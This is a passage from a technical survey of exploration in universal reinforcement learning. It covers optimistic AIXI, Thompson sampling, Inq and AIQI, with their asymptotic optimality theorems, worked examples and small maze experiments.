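| Optimist with a growing set | step 36 | step 1,444 |

The optimist with the growing set finds the door before it has considered the correct unlocking time. If the door never unlocks, the agent makes only three tests in its first two million steps. The order of the list helps here, because every hypothesis on it concerns the door. A list of all computable environments would contain many other hypotheses that predict high reward, and the agent would check these first.

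The designer must choose how fast the budget grows. If it grows slowly, the agent makes fewer errors in the long run, but the true environment enters the set of hypotheses later. The agent can't stop adding hypotheses once it has added the true environment, because it can't tell when that has happened.

Sunehag and Hutter's result is weaker for random environments. Their agent eventually considers every environment on the list, but after each addition its hypotheses may disagree for an arbitrarily long time. They could not show that these periods take up a vanishing fraction of its time, and they left open whether the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues later proved that an agent that samples its hypotheses instead is asymptotically optimal in mean for countable classes of random environments.

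### AIXI with several priors

Optimism can also be added to AIXI itself. A single prior $\xi$ is enough if AIXI is never too pessimistic about the true environment. Suppose that from some step on, with probability 1,

$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \ge V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$$

AIXI's real value approaches $V^*_\xi$ by on-policy convergence, and $V^*_\xi$ is at least the optimal value. The gap between AIXI's value and the optimal value therefore goes to zero, which makes AIXI strongly asymptotically optimal in that environment. The Bayes agent with two levers violates the condition when lever B is good, because it expects 0.5 forever while the optimal value is 1.

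Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the condition with six squares in a row. The agent starts on the first square, where the reward is 0. The next four squares give −1 per step, and the last gives either +1 or −1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking to the end has a value of 0.31 if the last square gives +1. If it gives −1, the agent gets −1 for nine steps before it is back on the first square. An agent that considers both cases equally likely stays on the first square, because the walk has an expected value of −0.15.

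Their remedy is to add a third environment in which the last square gives a very large reward. For example, if a reward of 3 there has a prior weight of 10% and the other two cases split the rest equally, the walk has a small positive expected value, so the agent goes and learns what reward the last square actually gives. Falsely predicting a large reward makes the agent explore, whereas the dogmatic prior stops it from exploring by falsely predicting a punishment.

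With several priors, the designer doesn't need to find one that is optimistic enough everywhere. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic AIXI*, let AIXI maximise over a set $\Xi$ of priors as well as over policies:

$$\pi^\circ = \arg\max_\pi \max_{\xi \in \Xi} V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t})$$

The agent recalculates this at every step. It updates each prior by Bayes' rule and never discards one. The gap goes to zero with probability 1 if the set of priors is finite, every prior in it gives the true environment positive weight, and at least one prior is optimistic enough at every step from some point on. It doesn't have to be the same prior each time.

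Suppose one prior gives B a 5% chance of being the good lever and another gives it 15%. Trying B is worth 0.4775 under the first and 0.5325 under the second, while A is worth 0.5. The agent uses the higher value for B, so it tries B. A dogmatic prior in the set also does little harm if another prior lacks that dogma. In the earlier example, B was worth 0.9945 under the ordinary mixture, and the agent would act on that value however little B was worth under the dogmatic prior.

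Sunehag and Hutter suggest choosing several universal machines that seem natural, such as ones based on different programming languages. This makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, though they concede it doesn't fully solve the problem.

Optimism doesn't make AIXI optimal in every computable environment. Orseau's argument still works for any finite set of universal priors, because on-policy convergence holds for each of them and each gives positive weight to the hypothesis that staying home is rewarded. The abstract of *Optimistic AIXI* claims only that optimism "alleviates" the problem that AIXI stops exploring too early.

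### Is optimism rational?

The usual argument for Bayesian agents starts from bets. A bet gives the agent a certain reward, possibly negative, for each possible outcome. In their earlier *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Sunehag and Hutter derived probabilities from four axioms:

- The agent accepts or rejects every bet, or is willing to do either.
- It is willing to accept a bet exactly if it is willing to reject the reverse bet, in which all gains and losses change places.
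- If it accepts two bets, it also accepts their sum and any positive multiples of them.
- It accepts any bet that is certain to win.

An agent that satisfies these axioms behaves as if it had one fixed probability for each outcome and accepted bets with positive expected reward. If we treat a whole policy as a bet on the history it will produce, the agent is a Bayes agent.

To allow optimism, Sunehag and Hutter drop half of the second axiom. An agent that rejects a bet must still accept the reverse, but it may now accept both. They apply the other axioms to rejection instead, so the agent rejects sure losses and any sum of bets that it rejects individually. Such an agent behaves as if it had a set of probability distributions and accepted any bet with a positive expected reward under at least one of them. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler used sets of priors to describe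 cautious agents, which judge each choice by the worst prior in the set.

An agent that accepts both sides of a bet seems easy to exploit. Take the agent that considers two probabilities that lever B is good, 5% and 15%. In one bet, it gains 9 if B is good and loses 1.1 otherwise. It accepts because the expected reward is 0.415 at 15%. In another, it loses 9.1 if B is good and gains 1 otherwise. It accepts this one too, because the expected reward is 0.495 at 5%. Together, the two bets lose it 0.1 whether or not B is good.

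Sunehag and Hutter answer that an agent choosing actions in sequence takes only one bet at a time, so nobody can combine bets against it in this way. The agent also often sees a bet's outcome only if it accepts the bet, as with lever B, and what it learns can improve all its later choices.

A Bayes agent includes the value of information in its plans, but only within the horizon it plans for, and a real agent can rarely plan for its whole life. Sunehag and Hutter mention a program that approximates AIXI and plans only to the end of the current PacMan game, although it will play a thousand. Information that pays off in later games is worthless to such a planner. Sunehag and Hutter reserve the strict axioms for agents that can plan their whole lives and recommend optimism for the others. Even by their weaker axioms, the exploration phases of MERL and BayesExp are irrational.

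The argument is more convincing for agents with limited planning than for AIXI, which has no such limit. For AIXI, optimism means departing from the policy that is optimal under its own prior in order to succeed in more environments.

### Traps that might be good

An optimistic agent judges each action by the best hypothesis not yet ruled out, so it ignores even a very likely disaster. Suppose that in a class of 1,000 environments, a safe lever always gives a reward of 0.9 per step. A second lever leads to heaven (reward 1 forever) in one environment and to hell (reward 0 forever) in the other 999. The agent pulls the second lever at step 1 because the best possible value is 1. If it lands in hell, the gap between the optimal value and its own is 0.9 at that step and zero afterwards, since no action in hell can do better. This counts as one error, and the theorem allows about 46,000.

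The optimist at least has some reason to risk pulling the dangerous lever, and would leave it alone if the safe one gave a reward of 1. BayesExp might pull it just to learn what it does. Lattimore and colleagues observe that in some classes, an agent whose only goal was to minimise its number of errors should jump into a trap on purpose, since it can make no errors afterwards. They consider this a fault of the criterion. Sunehag and Hutter agree that error bounds alone don't guarantee good performance, so they also require the agent to act rationally.

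They also suggest that the agent first take a pessimistic step, ruling out every action that leads to disaster in some environment of its class, and then choose optimistically among the rest. With the two levers above, it would keep the safe one. But the pessimistic step may also rule out the best action. In Hutter's heaven-and-hell example it rules out both actions, so the agent has to reconsider them. In the class of all computable environments, every action leads to disaster in some environment that fits the history, so the pessimistic step would rule out every action.

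## Thompson sampling: acting on one hypothesis at a time

A Thompson sampling agent picks one hypothesis at random, with a probability equal to its current belief in it, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. An optimistic agent instead acts on the most promising hypothesis, and a Bayes agent acts on the average of all hypotheses. William Thompson proposed the method for bandit problems in 1933. In 2016, Leike and colleagues proved that a version of it is asymptotically optimal in mean in general environments.

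### The algorithm

The agent has a prior over a countable class of environments and updates it by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does. It also has thresholds $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \ldots$ that decrease to zero. It repeats two steps:

1. It draws an environment $\rho$ at random from its posterior $w(\cdot \mid h_{<t})$.
2. It follows $\pi^*_\rho$, the optimal policy for $\rho$, for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.

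The agent keeps updating its beliefs during the second step but doesn't use them until the next draw. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, describe the difference from a Bayes agent in terms of what each one averages. The Bayes agent averages the environments and then finds the best policy for the result. Thompson sampling finds the best policy for each environment and then averages the policies:

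$$\pi_T = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \pi^*_\nu$$

In the two-lever example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 5% belief that B is good, a threshold of 0.01 commits the agent to 44 steps per draw. With probability 95% it draws the hypothesis that B is bad, pulls A for 44 steps and learns nothing. Otherwise it pulls B. On average, the agent spends 19 draws on A, or about 840 steps, before it tries B. If its belief were one in a million, the average wait would be 44 million steps.

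If B is bad, the first pull shows this, but the agent keeps pulling it for the other 43 steps. This commitment lets the agent complete long tests, although it can waste steps, as it does here. Suppose a prize requires 44 particular actions in a row, and the agent gives the prize a 5% chance of existing. If the agent drew a new hypothesis at every step, it would have to draw the right one 44 times in a row, with a probability of about $10^{-57}$. With one draw per phase, the probability is 5%.

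Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed Thompson sampling for general environments in 2010, with the agent drawing a new hypothesis at every step. Their convergence proof required a finite class and two strong assumptions, one about how the posterior behaves and one about how similar the environments are. The 2016 version requires neither assumption. It redraws once per horizon, as Malcolm Strens had suggested for Markov decision processes in 2000.

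### Three groups of hypotheses

Leike explains why the method works by sorting the environments $\rho$ in the class into three groups at each draw:

- **Good enough.** The optimal policy for $\rho$ is also close to optimal in the true environment $\mu$.
- **Overestimates.** The optimal value in $\rho$ is higher than in $\mu$.
- **Underestimates.** The optimal value in $\rho$ is lower than in $\mu$.

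If the agent draws an overestimate, it gets less reward than the hypothesis predicts, and Bayes' rule lowers that hypothesis's weight. The same happens if a hypothesis predicts the optimal value correctly but recommends the wrong plan, because following that plan also yields less than predicted. Underestimates are more dangerous because the agent may get exactly the reward they predict. If lever B is good, "B is bad" is an underestimate, and pulling A provides no evidence against it, so a Bayes agent can keep pulling A forever.

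Thompson sampling avoids this problem because the first group always contains at least the true environment, whose posterior weight does not go to zero. The agent therefore keeps drawing good hypotheses from time to time. When it acts on one, it earns more reward than the underestimating hypotheses predicted was possible, and they lose weight.

Leike says this argument is not hard to turn into a proof for deterministic environments. In random environments, a low reward may be bad luck, so it is difficult to say how much the agent learns from following a bad policy. The published proof therefore uses a different argument.

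### The theorem

For every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_T}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_T}_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \to 0$$

The class can be any countable set of stochastic environments that contains the true one, such as the set of all computable environments. The discount function only needs a finite total weight, so the horizon can grow at any rate, whereas BayesExp needs a horizon that becomes negligible relative to the agent's age.

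The proof, like the analysis of AIXI, starts from the fact that an agent learns to predict the results of its own policy. It has four main steps.

With probability 1, the posterior weights converge. After some time they hardly change, and a finite set of environments holds almost all the weight. Let $w_{\min}$ be the lowest weight that any environment in this set has after that time.

As long as the agent follows $\pi_T$, the difference between each environment's predictions and the mixture's goes to zero on average over the posterior. An environment $\rho$ that the agent draws late therefore very probably makes nearly the same predictions as $\mu$ about the results of following $\pi_T$.

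**The predictions also agree for the optimal policy $\pi^*_\nu$ of every environment $\nu$ in the finite set.** This step fails for a Bayes agent. A Thompson sampling agent may draw $\nu$ at the next opportunity and follow $\pi^*_\nu$. A horizon that starts in the middle of one phase ends in the next, so the agent has to draw $\nu$ twice in a row to follow $\pi^*_\nu$ throughout, which has a probability of at least $w_{\min}^2$. If the predictions of $\mu$ and $\rho$ differed by $d$ for $\pi^*_\nu$, they would differ by at least $w_{\min}^2 d$ for $\pi_T$. The difference for $\pi_T$ goes to zero, so the difference for $\pi^*_\nu$ must too.

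**The values agree.** Suppose that for each of these plans, $\mu$ and $\rho$ now assign values that differ by less than $3\beta$. Then

$$V^*_\mu = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu < V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho + 3\beta \le V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho + 3\beta < V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu + 6\beta$$

The middle inequality holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy in $\rho$. The policy the agent drew is therefore within $6\beta$ of optimal in the true environment.

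Each of the first three steps may fail with a small probability, measured by $\delta$. The proof shows that the gap is below $6\beta$ with probability at least $1 - 6\delta$. With $\beta = \delta = 0.01$, the gap is below 0.06 with probability at least 94%, so its expected value is at most 0.12. As the agent ages, $\beta$ and $\delta$ can both be made as small as we like.

For $w_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\rho$ assign to any event under $\pi_T$ may differ by at most 0.0002. The proof doesn't establish when the predictions get this close. With the far-sighted weights $1/(k(k+1))$ it can take extremely long, because at a threshold of 0.01 each phase lasts 99 times the agent's current age, so the agent draws at steps 1, 100, 10,000 and one million. With a 5% belief in lever B, it has an 86% chance of not trying B before step one million.

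The theorem has been useful in game theory because it makes few assumptions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) considers several agents in a game whose rules they don't know. To each agent, the game and the other players form one environment. If that environment belongs to the class each agent considers, agents that are optimal in mean in this class, including Thompson samplers, converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own policy. Optimality in mean also gives Thompson sampling sublinear regret in recoverable environments, under the conditions described earlier.

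### Tests that never stop

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues show this for geometric discounting with an example they developed with Stuart Armstrong. An agent at home can stay there for a reward of 1/2, or step into a passage for a reward of 0. Halfway along, it can turn back, which takes another step without reward, or go on. In the environment $\nu_\infty$, going on leads home after two steps without reward. In $\nu_k$, the far end of the passage opens after step $k$, and going on then leads to a reward of 1.

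Suppose the true environment is $\nu_\infty$. Until the agent walks the whole passage, it has no evidence against any $\nu_k$, so each draw has at least a fixed chance of selecting one whose opening time has passed. With probability 1 the agent eventually walks the passage. This rules out every $\nu_k$ whose opening time has passed, but those with later opening times remain, and the same argument applies to them. The agent therefore walks the passage infinitely often.

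Halfway along, the best plan is to turn back, which has value $\gamma/2$. But the agent is still following the policy for $\nu_k$, so it goes on, and its value is at most $\gamma^2/2$. The gap at that moment is at least

$$\frac{\gamma - \gamma^2}{2}$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ this is $0.45 - 0.405 = 0.045$. The gap is the same at every test, so it can't converge to zero with probability 1. The expected gap still converges to zero because the tests become rarer. If each opening time has half the prior weight of the one before, then after a failed test at step $s$, the next draw has only about a $2^{-s}$ chance of leading to another test.

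Leike and colleagues expected that drawing a new hypothesis at every step could achieve strong asymptotic optimality, at least under strong assumptions on the discounting. The agent could then switch hypotheses halfway along the passage. But it would complete fewer tests, since it would draw a hypothesis it believed with 5% probability at both steps only once in 400 attempts on average.

The 2016 paper left open whether Thompson sampling meets the weak standard. Its theorem is about optimality in mean, which doesn't imply the weak standard. Later papers, including *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and the 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues, nevertheless describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal.

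With far-sighted discounting, Thompson sampling can fail to meet the weak standard. In the earlier example, up pays 1/2 and down pays 1/4, and in the environment's twins an unbroken run of downs from step $t$ to step $2t$ unlocks a reward of 1. Suppose the class contains only these environments, with weights $1/(k(k+1))$, and the prize does not exist. By the same reasoning as for the passage, the agent draws a twin infinitely often. Each time, it plays down for 99 times its current age. At the end of such a phase, the average gap over its whole life is at least about 0.12, however old it is. The average therefore does not go to zero, even though the probability of being in such a phase does.

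### What a Bayes agent would pay

Thompson sampling can seem very bad according to the agent's own beliefs. Leike gives the example of a bandit with one safe arm and $n$ uncertain arms, exactly one of which pays 1 while the others pay 0. Suppose the safe arm pays 0.95, there are 100 uncertain arms, each equally likely to be the good one, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

The Bayes agent pulls the safe arm forever. It earns 0.05 less per step than the good arm would give, a loss of 5 units over 100 steps. Thompson sampling never pulls the safe arm, because that arm isn't the best one in any environment of the class. It tries the uncertain arms in random order and pulls an average of 49.5 bad ones before it finds the good one, so its regret is about 50. At the start, the Bayes agent's plan has a value of 0.95, while Thompson sampling's has a value of about 0.10.

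The figure of 50 is for an agent that abandons an arm after one failed pull, but the algorithm as stated keeps pulling a bad arm until the phase ends. With phases of 44 steps, it tries at most three arms in 100 steps, and its expected regret is about 98.

Over a longer period, the comparison reverses. The Bayes agent goes on losing 0.05 per step, so its regret passes 49.5 at step 990. If Thompson sampling commits for 44 steps at a time, its total expected loss is 2,178, and the Bayes agent's regret reaches that only after about 43,600 steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Bayes agent at step 1 gives almost no weight to anything after the first hundred steps, which is why it considers the safe arm so much better.

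The designer can make the initial loss as small as desired. In AIXI's class, the mixture $\xi$ is itself one of the environments, so the designer can give it a prior weight of, say, 99% and leave 1% for the others. Evidence doesn't change this split, because $\xi$ and the mixture of the others make the same predictions. The agent therefore draws $\xi$ in 99% of its phases and behaves exactly like a Bayes agent during them. The theorem still applies, but exploration becomes a hundred times rarer. In the bandit with 44-step phases, the agent would need about 220,000 steps on average to find the good arm.

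An optimist would lose the same 50 units as Thompson sampling with single pulls, because some untried arm could always pay a reward of 1. Both methods would also ignore an arm that pays nothing but shows which arm is the good one. One pull of it would replace the entire search, but neither agent ever pulls it, because an agent that already knew the answer would go straight to the good arm. A Bayes agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ would pull it once, because the resulting value, 0.99, is higher than 0.95. Leike and colleagues report that Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári identified this problem in 2017, in bandits where the most efficient way to explore includes actions that are clearly not the best. BayesExp would favor such an arm.

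### Tests in small mazes

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), John Aslanides, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter compared several of these agents experimentally. Their main environment was a maze on a 10 by 10 grid. The agent could move in four directions or stand still, and it saw only which of the adjacent tiles were walls. It lost 1 point for each step on an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile, which looked like any other, contained a dispenser that gave 100 points with probability 0.75 per step.

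In the comparison with Thompson sampling, the agents knew the layout of the maze but not the dispenser's location, and they initially assigned equal probability to every possible tile. All used $\gamma = 0.99$, looked six steps ahead and planned by simulating 600 possible futures per step. The results are averages over 50 runs, typically of 200 steps each.

Thompson sampling did clearly worse than the Bayes agent. According to *AIXIjs*, the thesis behind the paper, none of its 50 runs found the dispenser before step 50. Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons:

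- The agent picks a tile, walks there and waits until the phase ends. Four steps without a reward would be enough to rule the tile out with more than 99% confidence, since a dispenser fails four times in a row with probability $0.25^4$, or 0.4%.
- If the agent picks a tile more than six steps away, its planner can't see the reward there and the agent does nothing useful.

A shorter phase would waste less time on wrong tiles, and a longer planning horizon would bring more tiles within reach. The experiments used one number for both the phase length and the horizon, so changing it to reduce one problem would worsen the other.

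Thompson sampling takes less computation because it plans with one environment at a time instead of up to 100. When both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and looked ten steps ahead, the gap narrowed, but the Bayes agent still did better. Thompson sampling beat Q-learning, a standard method that learns a table of action values and, in this test, took a random action 5% of the time. Q-learning's average reward was still negative after 200 steps.

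The thesis also compares three agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. The table shows the average percentage of reachable tiles that each had visited after 200 steps:

| Agent | Maze layout known | Maze layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 | 98.8 |
| Entropy-seeking, squared version | 66.2 | 86.9 |
| Entropy-seeking, logarithmic version | 65.9 | 72.7 |

When the layout was known, the information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser, so it wandered at random. The entropy-seeking agents stayed on the dispenser, the only source of noise in the maze. When Aslanides put a tile with random observations next to the start, they stayed on that tile instead and stopped exploring.

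It is hard to draw firm conclusions from the differences in reward, because both entropy-seeking agents earned more than the Bayes agent, which had the same prior and, unlike them, was trying to maximise reward. Aslanides expected the Bayes agent to do at least as well. He gave its planner more simulations, which didn't help, and he could neither find an error in the software nor explain the result. The planner may therefore account for part of the Bayes agent's lead over Thompson sampling, or may have reduced that lead.

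The agent in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and a threshold of 0.01, a phase should last 459 steps, more than twice as long as a whole run. The planner looks ahead six steps, which cover only about 6% of the discount weight. And the maze never changes, so the Bayes agent didn't face the kind of environment in which it stops exploring too early.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used the same software to compare Thompson sampling with BayesExp and their own agent, Inq, again over 50 runs with a six-step planning horizon. The three performed about equally well on grids of 10 by 10 tiles, but Thompson sampling did worse than the other two on grids of 20 by 20. Cohen and colleagues think this happened because Thompson sampling more often picked a dispenser location beyond its planning horizon and then moved at random, while the other two always had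 a reason to visit new tiles.

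## Inq and AIQI: agents that meet the strong standard or come close

Inq, the third agent in those maze tests, has a stronger guarantee than the other two. Cohen and colleagues proved that it is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments if its horizon stays bounded. Nobody had known whether any policy could achieve this. Inq looks for information as BayesExp does, but it reconsiders at every step whether to continue.

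### Expeditions without commitment

At each step, Inq considers exploratory plans of every length. An expedition of length $m$ is the plan for $m$ steps that has the highest expected information gain. Inq also considers expeditions that it could have begun earlier and that would still be under way. It takes the action prescribed by the expedition of length $m$ that began $k$ steps ago with probability

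$$\rho(m,k) = \min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V_{\mathrm{IG}}\Big\}$$

where $V_{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information gain that Inq expected from this expedition at its start, and $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. An expedition of length $m$ has $m$ possible starting points, and all expeditions of that length together get at most $1/(m(m+1))$. These limits are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on for lengths 1, 2, 3 and up, and they sum to 1. The second term makes the agent explore less as it has less left to learn.

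BayesExp waits until its threshold falls below the available information gain $V$. With the threshold $1/\sqrt{t}$, this happens at about step $1/V^2$. Inq has a chance of at least $V$ at every step (with $\eta = 1$, and as long as the first term isn't smaller), so it waits at most $1/V$ steps on average. For three tests from the earlier examples that need only one exploratory choice, this makes a large difference:

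| Test | Information gain in bits | BayesExp starts | Inq's average wait is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever B, with a 5% belief that it is good | 0.286 | step 13 | 3.5 steps |
| Lever B, with odds of 100 to 1 that it leads to hell | 0.080 | step 156 | 12.5 steps |
| The corridor, after a failed test at step 40 | $3.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | about step $7 \times 10^{20}$ | 26 billion steps |

Inq is much slower when a test needs many choices in a row. Suppose that three downs in a row unlock a prize, and that the Bayes-optimal action is always up. At first, Inq can learn only from expeditions of length 3 or more, whose total probability is at most 1/3. After one down, expeditions of length 2 also help, so the limit rises to 1/2, and after two downs it rises to 1. The probability that Inq completes the run at its first attempt is therefore at most $1/3 \times 1/2 \times 1 = 1/6$. If the prize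 requires 44 particular actions, the limit is $1/44!$, or about $4 \times 10^{-55}$. A Thompson sampling agent that assigns 5% probability to that prize would complete the sequence in 5% of its phases.

Cohen and colleagues concede that this may seem inefficient, but an agent that committed itself to long expeditions would fail the strong standard.

### Why Inq's gap disappears

The theorem requires the true environment to have a positive prior weight, and its proof uses a prior with finite entropy. The theorem also requires a bounded horizon, which means that for every $\varepsilon$ some fixed number of steps covers all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight, whatever the agent's age. Geometric discounting satisfies this, with 44 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

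The proof first shows that the exploration probability goes to zero. Write $\rho$ for the probability that Inq takes the first step of a new expedition of length $m$. It has the same probability of taking each later step, so it completes the expedition with probability at least $\rho^m$. It then learns at least $\rho/\eta$ on average. Each opportunity therefore adds at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$ to its expected knowledge, but the total it can learn is limited by the entropy of the prior. In the true environment $\mu$ this gives

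$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \rho_t^{\,m+1}\Big] \le \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}$$

An infinite sum of non-negative terms can stay finite only if the terms go to zero. However, the bound on the sum can be very loose. The corridor prior has an entropy of 2 bits and gives "never unlocks" a weight of 1/2, so for $m = 3$ and $\eta = 1$ the right-hand side is 12. This still allows the expected number of steps with $\rho$ above 1% to be as high as 1.2 billion.

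Since $\rho$ is the smaller of a constant and a multiple of the information gain, it can go to zero only if the information gain does too. When it does, the mixture correctly predicts the results of every plan of length $m$, as with BayesExp. With a bounded horizon, one value of $m$ is enough at every age, so the Bayes-optimal plan becomes almost optimal in the true environment.

Inq also eventually loses little value from its remaining exploration. If its probability of exploring stays below 0.001, it follows the Bayes-optimal plan for 44 steps with a probability of at least 95.7%. Exploration then lowers its value by at most 0.043, and this loss shrinks to zero as the probability of exploring does.

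Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof does not apply to Inq because, unlike a deterministic policy, Inq will probably abandon a test at the next step, so starting one hardly lowers its value. In the passage where Thompson sampling had a gap of 0.045 halfway through every test, an Inq agent that has run for a long time turns back with probability close to 1.

The argument fails for a horizon that grows without bound. The proof shows that predictions become accurate for every fixed length, but not that they improve fast enough for a length that keeps increasing. Cohen and colleagues therefore doubt that an agent with an unbounded horizon can meet the strong standard.

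Inq is incomputable for the class of all computable environments, as every strongly optimal agent must be, but a computer could run it for a finite class.

### Predicting returns instead of the world

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues remarked that the complexity of exploration needed in general environments might surprise readers. Simpler methods, such as taking a random action at a small fixed rate, were asymptotically optimal only in much narrower classes of environments. But in February 2026, Kim and Lee showed that this simple method also comes close to asymptotic optimality in general environments, with a small permanent gap.

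AIQI (short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction") predicts its own future reward after each possible action, without modeling its environment. All the earlier agents with guarantees in general environments instead predict percepts and use these predictions to evaluate plans. Many practical learning programs work like AIQI, but whether such an agent could be optimal in general environments had been an open problem.

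AIQI uses geometric discounting and counts rewards over $H$ steps:

$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

It rounds this return down to one of $M$ equally spaced levels. A Bayesian predictor $\psi$, a mixture of many hypotheses about returns, gives the probability of each level $z$ after the current history and a candidate action $a$. AIQI's estimate for the action is the average

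$$\hat{Q}(h_{<t},a) = \sum_{z} z\,\psi(z \mid h_{<t}a)$$

It takes the action with the highest estimate with probability $1-\tau$, and otherwise picks an action at random, with equal probabilities.

In the two-lever example with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose that B is good but AIQI's estimates favour A. With $\tau = 0.001$, AIQI pulls B by accident about once in 2,000 steps. A single pull of B followed by a return to A is worth $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, compared with 0.5 for staying with A. Once the predictor has learned this, AIQI starts to choose B. It then pulls B more often, so the return that follows each pull rises, eventually to almost 1. AIQI improves without planning to, because it only chooses the best next action given how it expects to behave afterwards, and it updates those expectations as its behaviour improves.

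AIQI cannot calculate a step's return immediately, which complicates learning. With $H = 66$, it must wait for 66 rewards. Kim and Lee therefore use $N$ predictors in rotation, where $N$ is at least $H$. Each predicts only at every $N$th step, and by then the return from its previous turn is available.

### A permanent gap of at most ε

Kim and Lee's theorem concerns a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that the designer chooses in advance. With suitable settings, AIQI satisfies

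$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\big(V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\hat\pi}_\mu(h_{<t})\big) \le \varepsilon$$

with probability 1, where $\hat\pi$ is AIQI's policy. This is strong asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality: the gap may rise above $\varepsilon$ for a long time, but it eventually ends at or below $\varepsilon$, up to an amount that shrinks to zero. The theorem requires

$$\tau \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10}, \qquad M \ge \frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}, \qquad N \ge H + \log_\gamma\frac{\varepsilon}{5}$$

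and a return horizon $H$ that leaves out at most a fraction $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ of the discount weight. The settings for three cases are:

| Setting | $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of random actions $\tau$, at most | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Return levels $M$, at least | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
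| Return horizon $H$ | 66 | 88 | 917 |
| Period $N$, at least | 104 | 147 | 1,307 |

The proof compares AIQI with an agent that deviates from AIQI's policy for one step. Because AIQI picks the action with the highest estimate, one deviation can gain only a little. Kim and Lee show that the full gap is at most this small gain plus $\gamma$ times the expected gap one step later, after a suitably chosen action. They apply this inequality repeatedly. In the first case of the table, 39 repetitions leave at most $0.9^{39} \approx 0.016$ of the original gap, and the gains from single deviations add up to a limited total.

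The requirements divide the tolerance of 0.1 equally among five sources of loss, allowing up to 0.02 for each: rounding the returns, cutting them off after 66 steps, acting at random, what remains after the repetitions, and errors in the predictor.

AIQI needs its random actions because the predictor has to be accurate even after actions that AIQI rarely takes. With two actions and $\tau = 0.001$, AIQI follows any given 39-step plan with a probability of at least $0.0005^{39}$, however long it has been running, so on-policy convergence eventually makes the predictions accurate for that plan too.

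But $0.0005^{39}$ is about $2 \times 10^{-129}$. For the proof to guarantee a gap of 0.1, the predictor's error has to fall to about that size, and the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. Random actions are a slow way to explore even for short tests. If AIQI's estimates favour up, it completes three downs in a row about once in 8 billion attempts.

The final gap can be much smaller than the tolerance. In the lever example, AIQI eventually pulls A by accident once in 2,000 steps and loses 1/2 each time, so its gap is about 0.00025. The gap never reaches zero because the random actions never stop. Kim and Lee extend the theorem to other discount weights that fall at least as fast as some geometric sequence. This condition excludes growing horizons, which are also excluded for Inq.

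Kim and Lee also prove that a policy which is strongly $\varepsilon$-optimal in every environment of a class eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value in the mixture over that class. The result applies to Inq for every $\varepsilon$. Both agents explore more than a Bayes agent at first, but in the long run Inq loses no value by the standard of its own beliefs, and AIQI loses at most $\varepsilon$.

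### A grain of truth

AIXI's class has to contain the true environment. AIQI's condition is harder to meet, because each of its $N$ predictors must include the true probabilities of AIQI's own returns among its hypotheses. Those returns depend on AIQI's actions, which AIQI chooses using the predictions, so the hypotheses have to describe an agent that uses those same hypotheses.

Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It arises whenever players try to predict each other, and for a long time game theorists knew only small classes of strategies that satisfied it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed time, or forever, but defects permanently once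 either player defects. A player who believes the opponent uses one of these strategies has a best reply that also belongs to the class.

The class of all computable strategies is harder to use. A Bayesian mixture over all of them is generally incomputable, so an agent that acts on the mixture may fall outside the class.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, solve this problem. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program produce output $\alpha$ with probability greater than $p$?" The program may use random bits and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

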